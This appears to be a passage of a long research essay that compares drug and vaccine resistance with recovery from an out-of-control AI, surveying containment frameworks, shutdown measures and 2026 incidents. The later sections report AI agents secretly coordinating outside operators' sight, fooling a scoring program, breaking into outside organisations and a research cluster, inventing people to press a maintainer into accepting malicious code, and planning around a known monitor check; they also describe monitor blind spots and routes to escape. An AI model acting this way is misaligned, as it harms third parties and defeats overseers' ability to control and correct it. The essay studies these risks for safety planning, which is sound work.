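| Share resistant to each drug | Resistant to one drug, per infection | Resistant to both, per infection | Resistant to both, per year worldwide |
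|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.0001 |

A doubly resistant parasite would appear about once in 10,000 years at the lower figure, while thousands would appear every year at the higher one, although most would die out before a mosquito picked them up. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for some drugs. *Propensity of selecting mutant parasites for the antimalarial drug cabamiquine* found about one resistant parasite in 24 million for a drug that any of roughly 11 single mutations could defeat.

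The calculation also assumes that resistance to each drug arises independently. It fails if one mutation protects against both drugs, or if one drug has already stopped working. Countries in Southeast Asia introduced combinations of artemisinin and mefloquine when resistance to mefloquine was already widespread. Mutations occur at random, but an opponent that plans, such as a misaligned AI, could work on both defences at once.

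Partial resistance to artemisinin weakens the protection that artemisinin gives its partner drug. Suppose a course of artemisinin normally leaves one parasite in 100 million alive, or 10,000 out of 10<sup>12</sup>. If partial resistance raises that to one in 10,000, 100 million parasites remain for the partner drug to kill. If one parasite in 100 million is resistant to the partner drug, the expected number that survive both drugs rises from 0.0001 to 1. *Temporal trends in artemisinin partial resistance and other antimalarial drug mutations* (2026) mentions adding a third drug or using several different combinations in the same country as possible responses.

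### Should doctors hit hard?

Doctors have long tried to prevent resistance by killing every germ in a patient as fast as possible, because fewer surviving germs means fewer chances for a resistant mutant to appear. In 1913 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich advised them to hit hard and early. White (2004) argued in *Antimalarial drug resistance* that combining drugs could prevent new resistance from emerging. At the time, artemisinins were the only class of malaria drug to which parasites had not developed resistance.

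Read and colleagues accept that killing germs quickly prevents some mutations, but object that it also helps any resistant germs already present. Most people with malaria carry several strains, which compete for red blood cells and other resources. In untreated mice, a rare resistant strain almost disappeared when it shared its host with a common sensitive one. When the researchers gave the mice a drug, the sensitive parasites died and the resistant ones multiplied in their place. They estimate that aggressive treatment could increase a resistant strain's transmission more than 100-fold if the strain makes up less than 1% of an infection.

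They also argue that aggressive treatment often comes too late to prevent mutations. In a patient with 10<sup>12</sup> parasites, every possible single mutation may have occurred before treatment starts. They make an exception for HIV, which mutates so fast that new resistance within the patient is a major threat. In tuberculosis, up to 99% of resistant cases are caught from someone who already had a resistant strain.

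Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) found in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* that treating malaria in mice less aggressively made the onward transmission of resistance more than 150 times less likely, without making the mice sicker.

Low doses have risks too. *Hyperparasitaemia and low dosing are an important source of anti-malarial drug resistance* argues that underdosing patients with very heavy infections helps resistance emerge. Both sides could be right about different doses. In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, Day and Read (2016) show that the risk of resistance typically peaks at an intermediate level of drug pressure. If so, the best dose is either the highest a patient can tolerate or the lowest that restores health, and a compromise between them could be the worst choice.

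None of this is a reason for patients to stop taking their pills early. The idea deserves testing, according to Read and colleagues, but mouse experiments cannot show that it is safe for people.

### When containment beats elimination

*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) works out when a doctor should contain an infection instead of trying to eliminate it. Containment means using just enough of the drug to keep the total number of germs at a level the patient can tolerate, called the acceptable burden, P. The surviving drug-sensitive germs compete with resistant ones, but some of their offspring become resistant through mutation.

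Let K be the number of germs at which competition would stop them multiplying, ε the share of offspring that become resistant, and R the number of resistant germs. If resistance has no other cost to the germ, each sensitive germ suppresses resistance in proportion to R/K and adds to it in proportion to ε(1 − P/K). The two effects balance when

R = ε(K − P)

Keeping sensitive germs alive slows the growth of resistance above this threshold but initially makes resistance worse below it. With K at 10<sup>12</sup>, P at 10<sup>11</sup> and ε at 10<sup>−8</sup>, the threshold is 9,000 resistant germs. A patient who starts with 100,000 resistant germs should therefore do better with containment, while one who starts with 100 may do better with aggressive treatment.

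In this model, containment can more than double the time before treatment fails, but only if the patient can tolerate a lot of germs. The time increased more than 2.5-fold in some cases where the acceptable burden was 80% of the level at which resistant germs would stop increasing on their own. Patients with bacterial meningitis, for example, can tolerate hardly any germs. Hansen and colleagues also warn against trying containment simply because aggressive treatment is likely to fail, since containment may fail sooner.

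The biggest practical problem is measuring R. In the example, the 9,000 resistant germs among 10<sup>11</sup> are about one in 11 million, far too few for most tests to detect. The model also covers only the patient. Someone who tolerates malaria parasites without feeling ill can still pass them on through mosquitoes.

*Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* (2020) supports the basic idea with a laboratory experiment that used computer-controlled doses to keep *E. coli* below a set density. Resistant bacteria took longer to exceed this limit when they had to compete with sensitive ones, but only if the limit was high enough.

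### Adaptive cancer therapy

Tumours also evolve. *Evolution-Informed Strategies for Combating Drug Resistance in Cancer* reports that a solid tumour usually contains many genetically different cells by the time doctors find it. Some of those cells may therefore already be resistant to treatment. In adaptive therapy, doctors shrink the tumour and then stop or reduce the drug. The Scientist's *Cancer Researchers Use Evolution to Target Drug Resistance* explains that sensitive cells then grow back and compete with the resistant ones. Doctors resume treatment when the tumour has regrown.

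Early results in mice were promising. In a 2009 experiment that Read and colleagues cite, mice on conventional treatment died of resistant tumours, while those on lighter treatment survived. Pedro Enriquez-Navas and colleagues later adjusted the dose to each tumour's response, aiming to stabilise the tumour rather than destroy it (ecancer's *Can we learn to live with--rather than kill--cancer?*). Most of their mice with breast cancer could eventually go without the drug for long periods.

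The best-known human trial of adaptive therapy took place at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Men with advanced prostate cancer stopped taking the drug abiraterone when a blood marker of the cancer had fallen by half, and resumed when the marker returned to its original level. In results published in 2022, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 men on adaptive therapy, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on continuous treatment. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways.

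A more basic objection is that cancer cells can become resistant without mutating, by switching to a state in which they tolerate the drug. *Adaptive cancer therapy*, a 2025 review, asks whether this could be the method's weak point. If sensitive cells switch easily, keeping them alive also keeps potential resistant cells alive. But *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (2021) argues that if the drug itself causes resistance, a lower dose is better because it causes less. Which effect matters more probably varies between cancers. Doctors have little evidence on this because drug trials usually look for the highest dose patients can tolerate and use it in later studies.

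### Why vaccines last longer than drugs

Most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples in British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after it was introduced, yet most vaccines have kept working for decades. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) gives two main reasons.

One difference between drugs and vaccines is timing. Patients usually take a drug once they are ill, when they already carry a vast number of germs. A vaccine prepares the immune system before infection, so the germs rarely become numerous enough to produce many mutants or to spread. Timing can also change the results of a single drug. HIV routinely became resistant to zidovudine when patients took it alone, but health workers who took it just after exposure to the virus cut their risk of infection fivefold.

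The other reason is that vaccines prompt the immune system to attack many targets. A drug often blocks a single step in a germ's chemistry, while a tetanus booster can produce about 100 different antibodies, and the mixture varies from person to person. A germ would need many mutations to escape them all, just as it would to resist a combination of many drugs.

The exceptions fit this explanation, because each of the vaccines lacked at least one of the two advantages:

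| Vaccine | Weakness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease, in chickens | Prevented illness but not infection or spread | The virus evolved past two generations of vaccine |
| Hepatitis B | Immunity relies on one site of nine amino acids | Single mutations let some viruses escape |
| Newer whooping cough vaccines | Few targets, and may not stop infection | Strains without one of the target proteins became more common |
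| Pneumococcus | All targets are on the bacterium's outer capsule | One strain escaped by exchanging genes with a strain the vaccine did not cover |

The explanation is persuasive, though Kennedy and Read developed it partly from these same cases. The vaccines remained useful despite resistance; the hepatitis B vaccine, for example, still prevents a great deal of disease. Influenza differs because the virus changes quickly even where nobody is vaccinated.

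COVID-19 was a chance to test the theory on new vaccines. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, published in November 2020 before the vaccines were in general use, Kennedy and Read urged companies to look for early signs of resistance in samples they were already collecting. Most of the leading vaccines targeted one viral protein and did not fully prevent infection, so the theory implied a risk of resistance. A year later, the Omicron variant infected large numbers of vaccinated people, though the virus was also under pressure from the immunity many people had from earlier infections. Protection against severe illness declined much less, which allowed governments to keep lifting restrictions while manufacturers updated the vaccines.

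## What plans exist for recovering from an AI that is out of control?

Governments lifted most COVID-19 restrictions while the virus was still circulating. People who plan for an out-of-control AI are more reluctant to lift restrictions while the AI still exists. They have also written far more about stopping it than about rebuilding afterwards.

The plans are recent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, including a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguished degrees of loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) built on that classification and treated recovery as a separate step.

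### Accidents, adversaries and three classes of severity

Gruetzemacher first asks whether people could regain control at all. If they could not, a response plan would be useless, and the only remedy is prevention. If they could, but only by making extreme sacrifices, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against them.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic interventions that stop a process and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An adversarial AI could wait for the reset, so officials would instead respond to it with increasingly severe measures, keeping each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

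The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Scale | Against an adversarial AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human approval at checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network and computing shutdowns, recall of robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks |
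| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

AI companies are already building Class 0 measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alarm about an AI agent must pause the agent unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because a mistaken pause does the company little harm.

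The step up to Class 1 is much larger. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably be in many, so officials might have to go straight from isolating a building to restricting a country's networks.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. Officials might also not know where the AI was running, and on-site backup power kept data centres going in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

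### An order borrowed from cybersecurity

Gruetzemacher's sequence closely follows a 2012 guide to computer security incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since replaced it. When intruders get into a company's network, its staff disconnect the affected machines, remove the intruders' software and any accounts they created, and only then restore normal service.

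| Four-phase model | NIST guide, 2012 | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation and preparedness | Preparation | Resilience |
| – | Detection and analysis | Detection and verification |
| Response | Containment | Containment |
| – | Eradication | Neutralization |
| Recovery | Recovery | Recovery |

The important addition in the NIST guide is eradication, which means removing the hazard. The four-phase model has no such stage because earthquakes and hurricanes end on their own. Under the NIST guide, responders also return to detection if they find more infected machines during the clean-up, which allows for a hazard that has not been fully removed. These two features make the guide a better starting point for a persistent hazard than the phase models.

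But the guide is for a single organisation in a working society. A company that has disconnected its network can buy new computers and hire outside experts, and its staff can still buy food. A country that had shut down its own networks would have less outside help, and if the shutdown were worldwide there might be none. In the earlier model of damage and repair, a self-reliant city lost all its function at a rate of damage that left a city with outside crews with half.

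China has applied a phase model to AI more directly. Its emergency law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and rescue, and "recovery and reconstruction". In 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Companies are supposed to review their own responses after an emergency has passed, which assumes that it will pass and that they will know when it has. Zhang and colleagues focus on the first two phases, which they compare to focusing on fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

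### Can recovery start before the AI is gone?

Responders could depart from the order of containment, neutralization and recovery either by lifting the restrictions while the AI survived or by keeping the restrictions and rebuilding under them.

Gruetzemacher rules out lifting the restrictions early because doing so would bring back nearly the original danger. People could even end up worse off than at the start, because the first shutdown would have used up their stocks of food and fuel and worn out their patience, and an adversarial AI might have learned from its failure.

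Gruetzemacher asks for complete neutralization, but nobody may be able to prove that against an opponent that can hide. A more practical rule would compare the cost of waiting with the benefit of the extra time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restrictions cost $20 billion a week and the AI's return would cost $1 trillion. Another week of searching is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a return by more than two percentage points. If the search has stopped finding anything and the chance remains at 10%, waiting longer only postpones the decision. This reasoning works for losses that people could survive, but if the AI's return could kill everyone, even a very small reduction in the chance would justify a long wait.

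The second departure is to recover under restrictions. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin with containment alone, although recovery would be harder and less likely to be complete. In this account, the only sure way to keep the AI from acting is to leave some or all restrictions in place indefinitely. For example, a country could restore its electricity but keep its networks, and people's own phones and computers, disconnected. If it had cut the power first, it could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on.

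This resembles Montserrat, where people rebuilt in the north while the south stayed closed, and it is the closest these plans come to a method for living with the hazard. But scientists on Montserrat knew where the volcano was. If officials shut down both power and networks and the AI's activity stopped, they might not know which shutdown had stopped it, and so which they could safely reverse.

The restrictions would also be hard to sustain if the AI were quiet, because people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

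A recovery under restrictions might also need a different measure of success. Gruetzemacher would judge it by speed and by whether people keep lawful government and the ability to change course later. Emergency control over every network would give its holders a great deal of power, and a recovery that left that power in a few hands would count as poor.

The framework gives much less detail on how to carry out a recovery. It names governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as priorities, but does not rank them or set a timetable. One of its few practical suggestions is that data centres should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnostic checks before returning to normal work. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the recovery step needs further development.

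### The harm done by containment

Containing the AI could do more damage than the AI had done by then. Shops, hospitals and ports order their supplies over computer networks, and Gruetzemacher warns that an outage lasting days could disrupt supply chains on an unprecedented scale. Losing electricity would be worse, and Class 2 measures could harm billions of people. The harm would keep growing until the AI was neutralized, so a slow search would lead to deaths.

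Shutdowns would interfere with repairs too. If the damage model assumes that a city relies on its own crews, function settles at 1 − h/r, where h is the rate of damage and r is the rate of repair. With h at 0.05 and r at 0.10, that is 50%. If a network shutdown cut h to 0.02 but crews without phones or spare parts worked at half speed, function would rise to 60%. If they worked at 30% of their usual speed, it would fall to 33%, which is lower than the 50% the city would have kept without containing the AI.

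Gruetzemacher proposes a threshold for each class of containment: officials should act when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. Suppose a shutdown would cost $500 billion and would stop all further damage. If the incident ends by itself after $200 billion of damage, officials who follow the rule never shut anything down, which is the right choice. If the damage keeps growing, they act once it reaches $500 billion and lose $1 trillion in total, twice the cost of acting at once. In this example, however the incident unfolds, they lose at most twice as much as they would have with the best choice in hindsight.

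The rule fails if the damage can jump from minor to irreversible, or if the AI becomes harder to contain while officials wait. Both could well happen with an adversarial AI. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher in effect relies on a forecast instead, reserving such measures for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its future. Officials would need very high confidence that this was happening, which Gruetzemacher concedes they might not be able to get quickly.

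Preparation can make the decision easier. Suppose a shutdown would kill 1 million people and has an even chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill 100 million. The shutdown saves lives on average if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 2%. If stores of food, medicine and fuel reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 200,000, that threshold would fall to 0.4%. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment, and expects it would make leaders more willing to act and might deter an AI from resisting. The deterrent effect is speculative, but the stores would be useful in a war or a pandemic even if no AI escaped. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

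### What RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology add

RAND, where Herman Kahn studied recovery from nuclear war, has published several studies of AI emergencies. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommend, for example, that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and that developers rehearse how staff would report a problem to their superiors. Their main recommendations cover detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, but not rebuilding.

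In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI or remove it. Vermeer finds none of them reliable. The pulses could wreck power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation. A complete internet shutdown is probably impossible, and even a successful one would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

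Vermeer also applies a different test of harm, under which a drastic measure makes sense only if it hurts the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurts people's ability to keep resisting. This suits an active opponent better than a comparison of total damage because it accounts for what people will need to continue resisting. But it leaves out what they will need to live on afterwards. In discussing whether one of the AI tools should have its own off switch, Vermeer remarks that recovery "might be a secondary concern". That may be true during a fight for survival, but a self-spreading tool that nobody could turn off might itself become a persistent hazard.

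RAND has also run exercises on the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concentrates on detection. Its February 2026 report lists seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The report combines them into warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. It leaves detailed advice on reducing the risk to later publications.

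A warning scale could help with recovery if officials could lift restrictions as the level fell, as they do on Montserrat when they reopen a zone. This scale would be hard to use that way because Level 0 requires that no indicator has appeared even in research, and the Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven already have. Since Level 0 cannot serve as an all clear, officials would have to settle for a lower level of concern and decide in advance which restrictions they could lift at each level.

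They would also need to trust the readings. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written after AI agents broke out of test environments that summer, argues that detection has not kept pace with what AI can do. Axios gives the example of Anthropic, which ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Running the same monitor again would not find those 20. During a recovery, simulated attacks could reveal such blind spots, as chickenpox reports did for the smallpox campaign, if the simulations resembled the real AI's behavior closely enough.

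Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are preparing for how the public would react to a disaster. The public's reaction could affect recovery, since people may refuse to let the same companies help restore their power and water.

### Would there be anything left to recover?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It would have aims nobody intended and would use the world's resources for them. People could be confident that it would win without foreseeing how, like a beginner playing a chess program. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first one. If they are right, a recovery plan is pointless and the only useful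 policy is not to build such a system. Gruetzemacher thinks assumptions like these explain why so few people have studied how to manage an AI that escapes.

Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) takes the opposing view, arguing that human extinction "wouldn't be that easy". In the study of last resorts, Vermeer writes that an AI would need goals that set it against people, deep integration with important systems, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance to threaten humanity's existence. People could try to deny it the last two. An AI that still needed technicians to run its power stations would have a reason to keep some of them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a patient AI would wait until it had robots to do that work.

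Other RAND researchers argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to physical and mathematical limits. For example, it could not guess a sufficiently long random password in any useful amount of time. Gruetzemacher wants to design safeguards around such limits. Every large power station could have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and require two people to authorise a restart in person. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. These measures would also help in a recovery, because people restoring the grid would know they could turn it off again.

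Such protection is usually called "hardening". *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that, if it worked, it would also protect against a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed a terrorist, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power.

The argument from limits holds for the mathematics but not for the people and products around it. Someone has to write the software for the locks, and an AI could persuade or deceive whoever holds the keys. The RAND researchers accept this and aim to close the routes that are certain to work, so that an AI would have to rely on risky ones such as persuasion, where it might fail or give itself away. Gruetzemacher adds that many of these protections would do little unless countries adopted them worldwide, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a project.

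The two sides mostly have different systems in mind, so they disagree less about the value of planning than it may seem. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about an AI far more capable than any human. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on its report says people would lose control "gradually, and then suddenly", which suggests that weaker systems may cause trouble first. A recovery plan would be worth having for those incidents even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. The plan could do harm if it persuaded governments that building a superintelligence was an acceptable risk, just as critics feared civil defence would make leaders more willing to fight a nuclear war.

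Gruetzemacher notes that if people could never regain control, they might survive but be permanently pushed aside. The framework has no response or recovery plan for that case, although the survivors would still need food, clean water and medicine.

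## How far does a persistent misaligned AI resemble an enemy, an insurgency or a disease?

If an AI got out of control, an epidemiologist might advise searching for every copy, a counterinsurgency officer might advise securing one area at a time, and a diplomat might ask what the AI wanted. The AI agents that got into other organisations' computers in 2026 give some evidence of which advice would help. None is known to still be running, so they are better evidence of how such agents behave than of how long they could last.

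### What happened in 2026

The largest incident began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May agents that the company meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages in a shared software service. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. They then restarted their tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

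In this small-scale failed recovery, OpenAI restored a damaged service while the unusually persistent model that had damaged it was still in use. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) counts three rounds in which the agents' network formed, collapsed and formed again.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the second round. METR, which tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, so the agents worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They gained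 nothing because the scoring program did not make the check they were trying to get around.

Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert led staff to begin stopping the runs.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had got into the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so they had not broken out of anything. The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, but the oldest realised this and carried on. Anthropic halted all such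 tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem.

In 10 of 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents that had deliberately been given internet access took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, which came three days after the behaviour began.

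Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, notes that OpenAI alone later identified six more incidents, and in September the company reported that agents had entered Australian and American government databases. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects that calling agents "rogue" excuses companies that had not restricted them. This criticism is fair for several of these cases but weaker for the July attack, in which agents used a previously unknown flaw to get around existing restrictions.

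In the three best-documented cases, the operators could end the incident because they controlled the computers the agents were running on. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) therefore distinguishes full escape, in which an AI would keep running beyond its developer's reach, from breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment. The last two have already happened. In October, Sourbut judged full escape still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

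None of these incidents was an attack by people using AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-copying programs that people launch from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. This matters for recovery because police can arrest a person who launches an attack, and governments can threaten a state that does.

### The 100,000 rogue AIs that did not appear

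*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an offshoot of the *AI 2027* scenario, imagines full escape on a large scale. In the story, a company releases a capable model in mid-2026 for anyone to download, and some users set it loose. By November, about 100,000 copies are running without human control. About 70% of them try to earn money, 20% wage cyberwar and only 3% have destructive goals. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they go after the most harmful first.

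No population of AIs surviving on its own had come to light by the end of November 2026. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts that year's headlines into a breakout, a misconfigured test, a security weakness in a coding tool and a controlled study. None involved such a population.

The scenario was roughly right about when agents would be able to break into well-defended systems, but so far it has been wrong about their ability to support themselves. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed each time.

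Laboratory evidence on replication is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds weak support in one 2025 study for the idea that models can replicate autonomously, and weak evidence against it in another. Neither study shows a model replicating for long without human help. In AISI's tests, models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model try it unprompted.

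The events in the scenario may still happen later. Their trigger was a public release, whereas the agents of July 2026 were running in a company's internal tests, and OpenAI expects openly available models to match them soon. A few escaped copies may also be running unnoticed now, since a dozen might not leave the trail of unpaid bills and fraud complaints that a population of 100,000 probably would.

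### Six properties compared

The comparison depends on what kind of AI people face. It could be many fairly weak agents that copy themselves from machine to machine but are shut out of most computing power, or a single, far more capable system embedded in infrastructure people depend on, such as power grids, ports and banks. Neither exists yet, so the last two columns are judgements based on much weaker systems.

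| Property | Wartime enemy | Insurgency | Disease | Many weak agents | One capable, embedded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself? | No, it recruits | No, it recruits | Yes, in living hosts | Yes, where it can get computing power | It could, but may not need to |
| How fast does it adapt? | Weeks to months | Days to months | Usually months to years | Hours to days | Possibly faster than people can follow |
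| Does it plan and deceive? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unevenly | Yes, probably well |
| Can people deter it or bargain with it? | Yes, and it can surrender | Sometimes | No | Hardly, since nobody speaks for all of them | Perhaps, but it would be hard to enforce a deal |
| What does it need from people? | Factories, food and fuel | Food, shelter and silence | Human bodies, for many diseases | Computers, electricity, network access | The same systems people need |
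| Can people verify its absence? | Usually | Partly | For some diseases | Running copies, perhaps; stored ones, no | Probably not without replacing the equipment |

### Many weak agents and the disease comparison

Epidemiology fits the weak agents best, because their numbers depend on how fast they copy themselves and how fast defenders remove them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that such agents persist if new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down (λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>). The first rate divided by the second is the average number of copies each agent makes before someone removes it, which is similar to a disease's reproduction number, R.

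Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent makes 0.2 copies a week and defenders remove agents at a rate of 0.1 a week. R, the average number of copies an agent makes before it is removed, is then 2, and the population doubles about every seven weeks. If cloud companies deny the agents 60% of the computers they would have used, copying falls to 0.08 a week and R to 0.8. The population then shrinks, but 100,000 agents would take about 11 years to disappear. If defenders also raised the removal rate to 0.5 a week, the agents would disappear in about six months. People would have to rebuild while agents were still active in either case, but a government could plan for six months of strict controls much more easily than for 11 years of looser ones.

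The calculation assumes that agents try computers at random, the way a virus reaches people. An agent could instead learn which computers are protected and avoid them. Protecting 90% of computers would then do little to slow the agents until they had filled the other 10%. Protection would limit the number of agents without eliminating them.

Removing agents one at a time may also be less effective than it looks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers released a self-copying AI program into an isolated network. Copies often failed to get into a machine, but others kept trying until one succeeded, and no copy was essential to the rest.

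Azhar recalls the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. It reached about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. But unlike an AI that can adapt, the worm could not find new ways into computers, so once engineers had a fix, the fix kept working.

AI agents can adapt far faster than pathogens because they can tell each other what they have learned. Artemisinin resistance in malaria parasites took more than a decade to become dominant in parts of Cambodia. On 11 July 2026, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, another confirmed it, and hundreds of others switched to exploiting it the same day.

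A misaligned AI, unlike a pathogen, could also read the recovery plan. OpenAI's agents found the research paper that described their test and spent days planning around a check it mentioned. An agent with internet access could similarly plan around a published timetable for restoring a power grid. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents were misled, which suggests that defenders might gain something by not publishing every detail. But residents and repair crews would find it hard to follow a recovery plan they cannot read.

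*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that no single party could enforce a shutdown everywhere once such a population was loose. Smallpox eradication had the same weakest-link problem, since it depended on the last country with the disease, but some people might also profit from the agents. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, cloud providers earn so much from renting computers to rogue AIs that they oppose identity checks, and some countries welcome the extra labour. The merchants who profited from Sudan's famine had similar reasons not to want it to end.

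### Why better services would not win over an AI

Herbst (2026), in *The Movie We Can't Make*, compares OpenAI's agents to an insurgent cell, and parts of METR's account support the comparison. One agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. It assigned some agents to recruit others for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test. The agents also hid among legitimate activity, as insurgents do in a village.

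But insurgents have bodies, families and usually a constituency, so most depend on villagers whom a working clinic might win over. AI agents need electricity and computing power, and they can take both without anyone's goodwill. In this respect they are more like the outside fighters near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. Rebuilding a hospital would still be worthwhile, but it would not weaken the agents, and any new computers in it might give them somewhere else to run.

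An insurgent may also hesitate to die, but a copy of an AI has much less to lose if other copies will continue its work. METR found agents volunteering for experiments that crashed their own runs. Shutting down or capturing some copies is therefore unlikely to deter the rest.

Agents that object to an attack might serve as a substitute for informers. OpenAI found that some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. If developers could train agents to alert people as well as refuse, defenders might learn of an attack from agents inside it. That would take a large change in behaviour. METR found 533 agents active on the message board as the attack on Hugging Face grew, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

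### Could people make a deal with it?

Wars can end by surrender because a government can order its forces to stop and most of them will obey. Nobody could give that order to thousands of separate agents. OpenAI's agents developed words for holding and vetoing each other's actions, and they often respected these holds and vetoes, but one group complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Defenders who reached an agreement with some agents would still have to remove the others.

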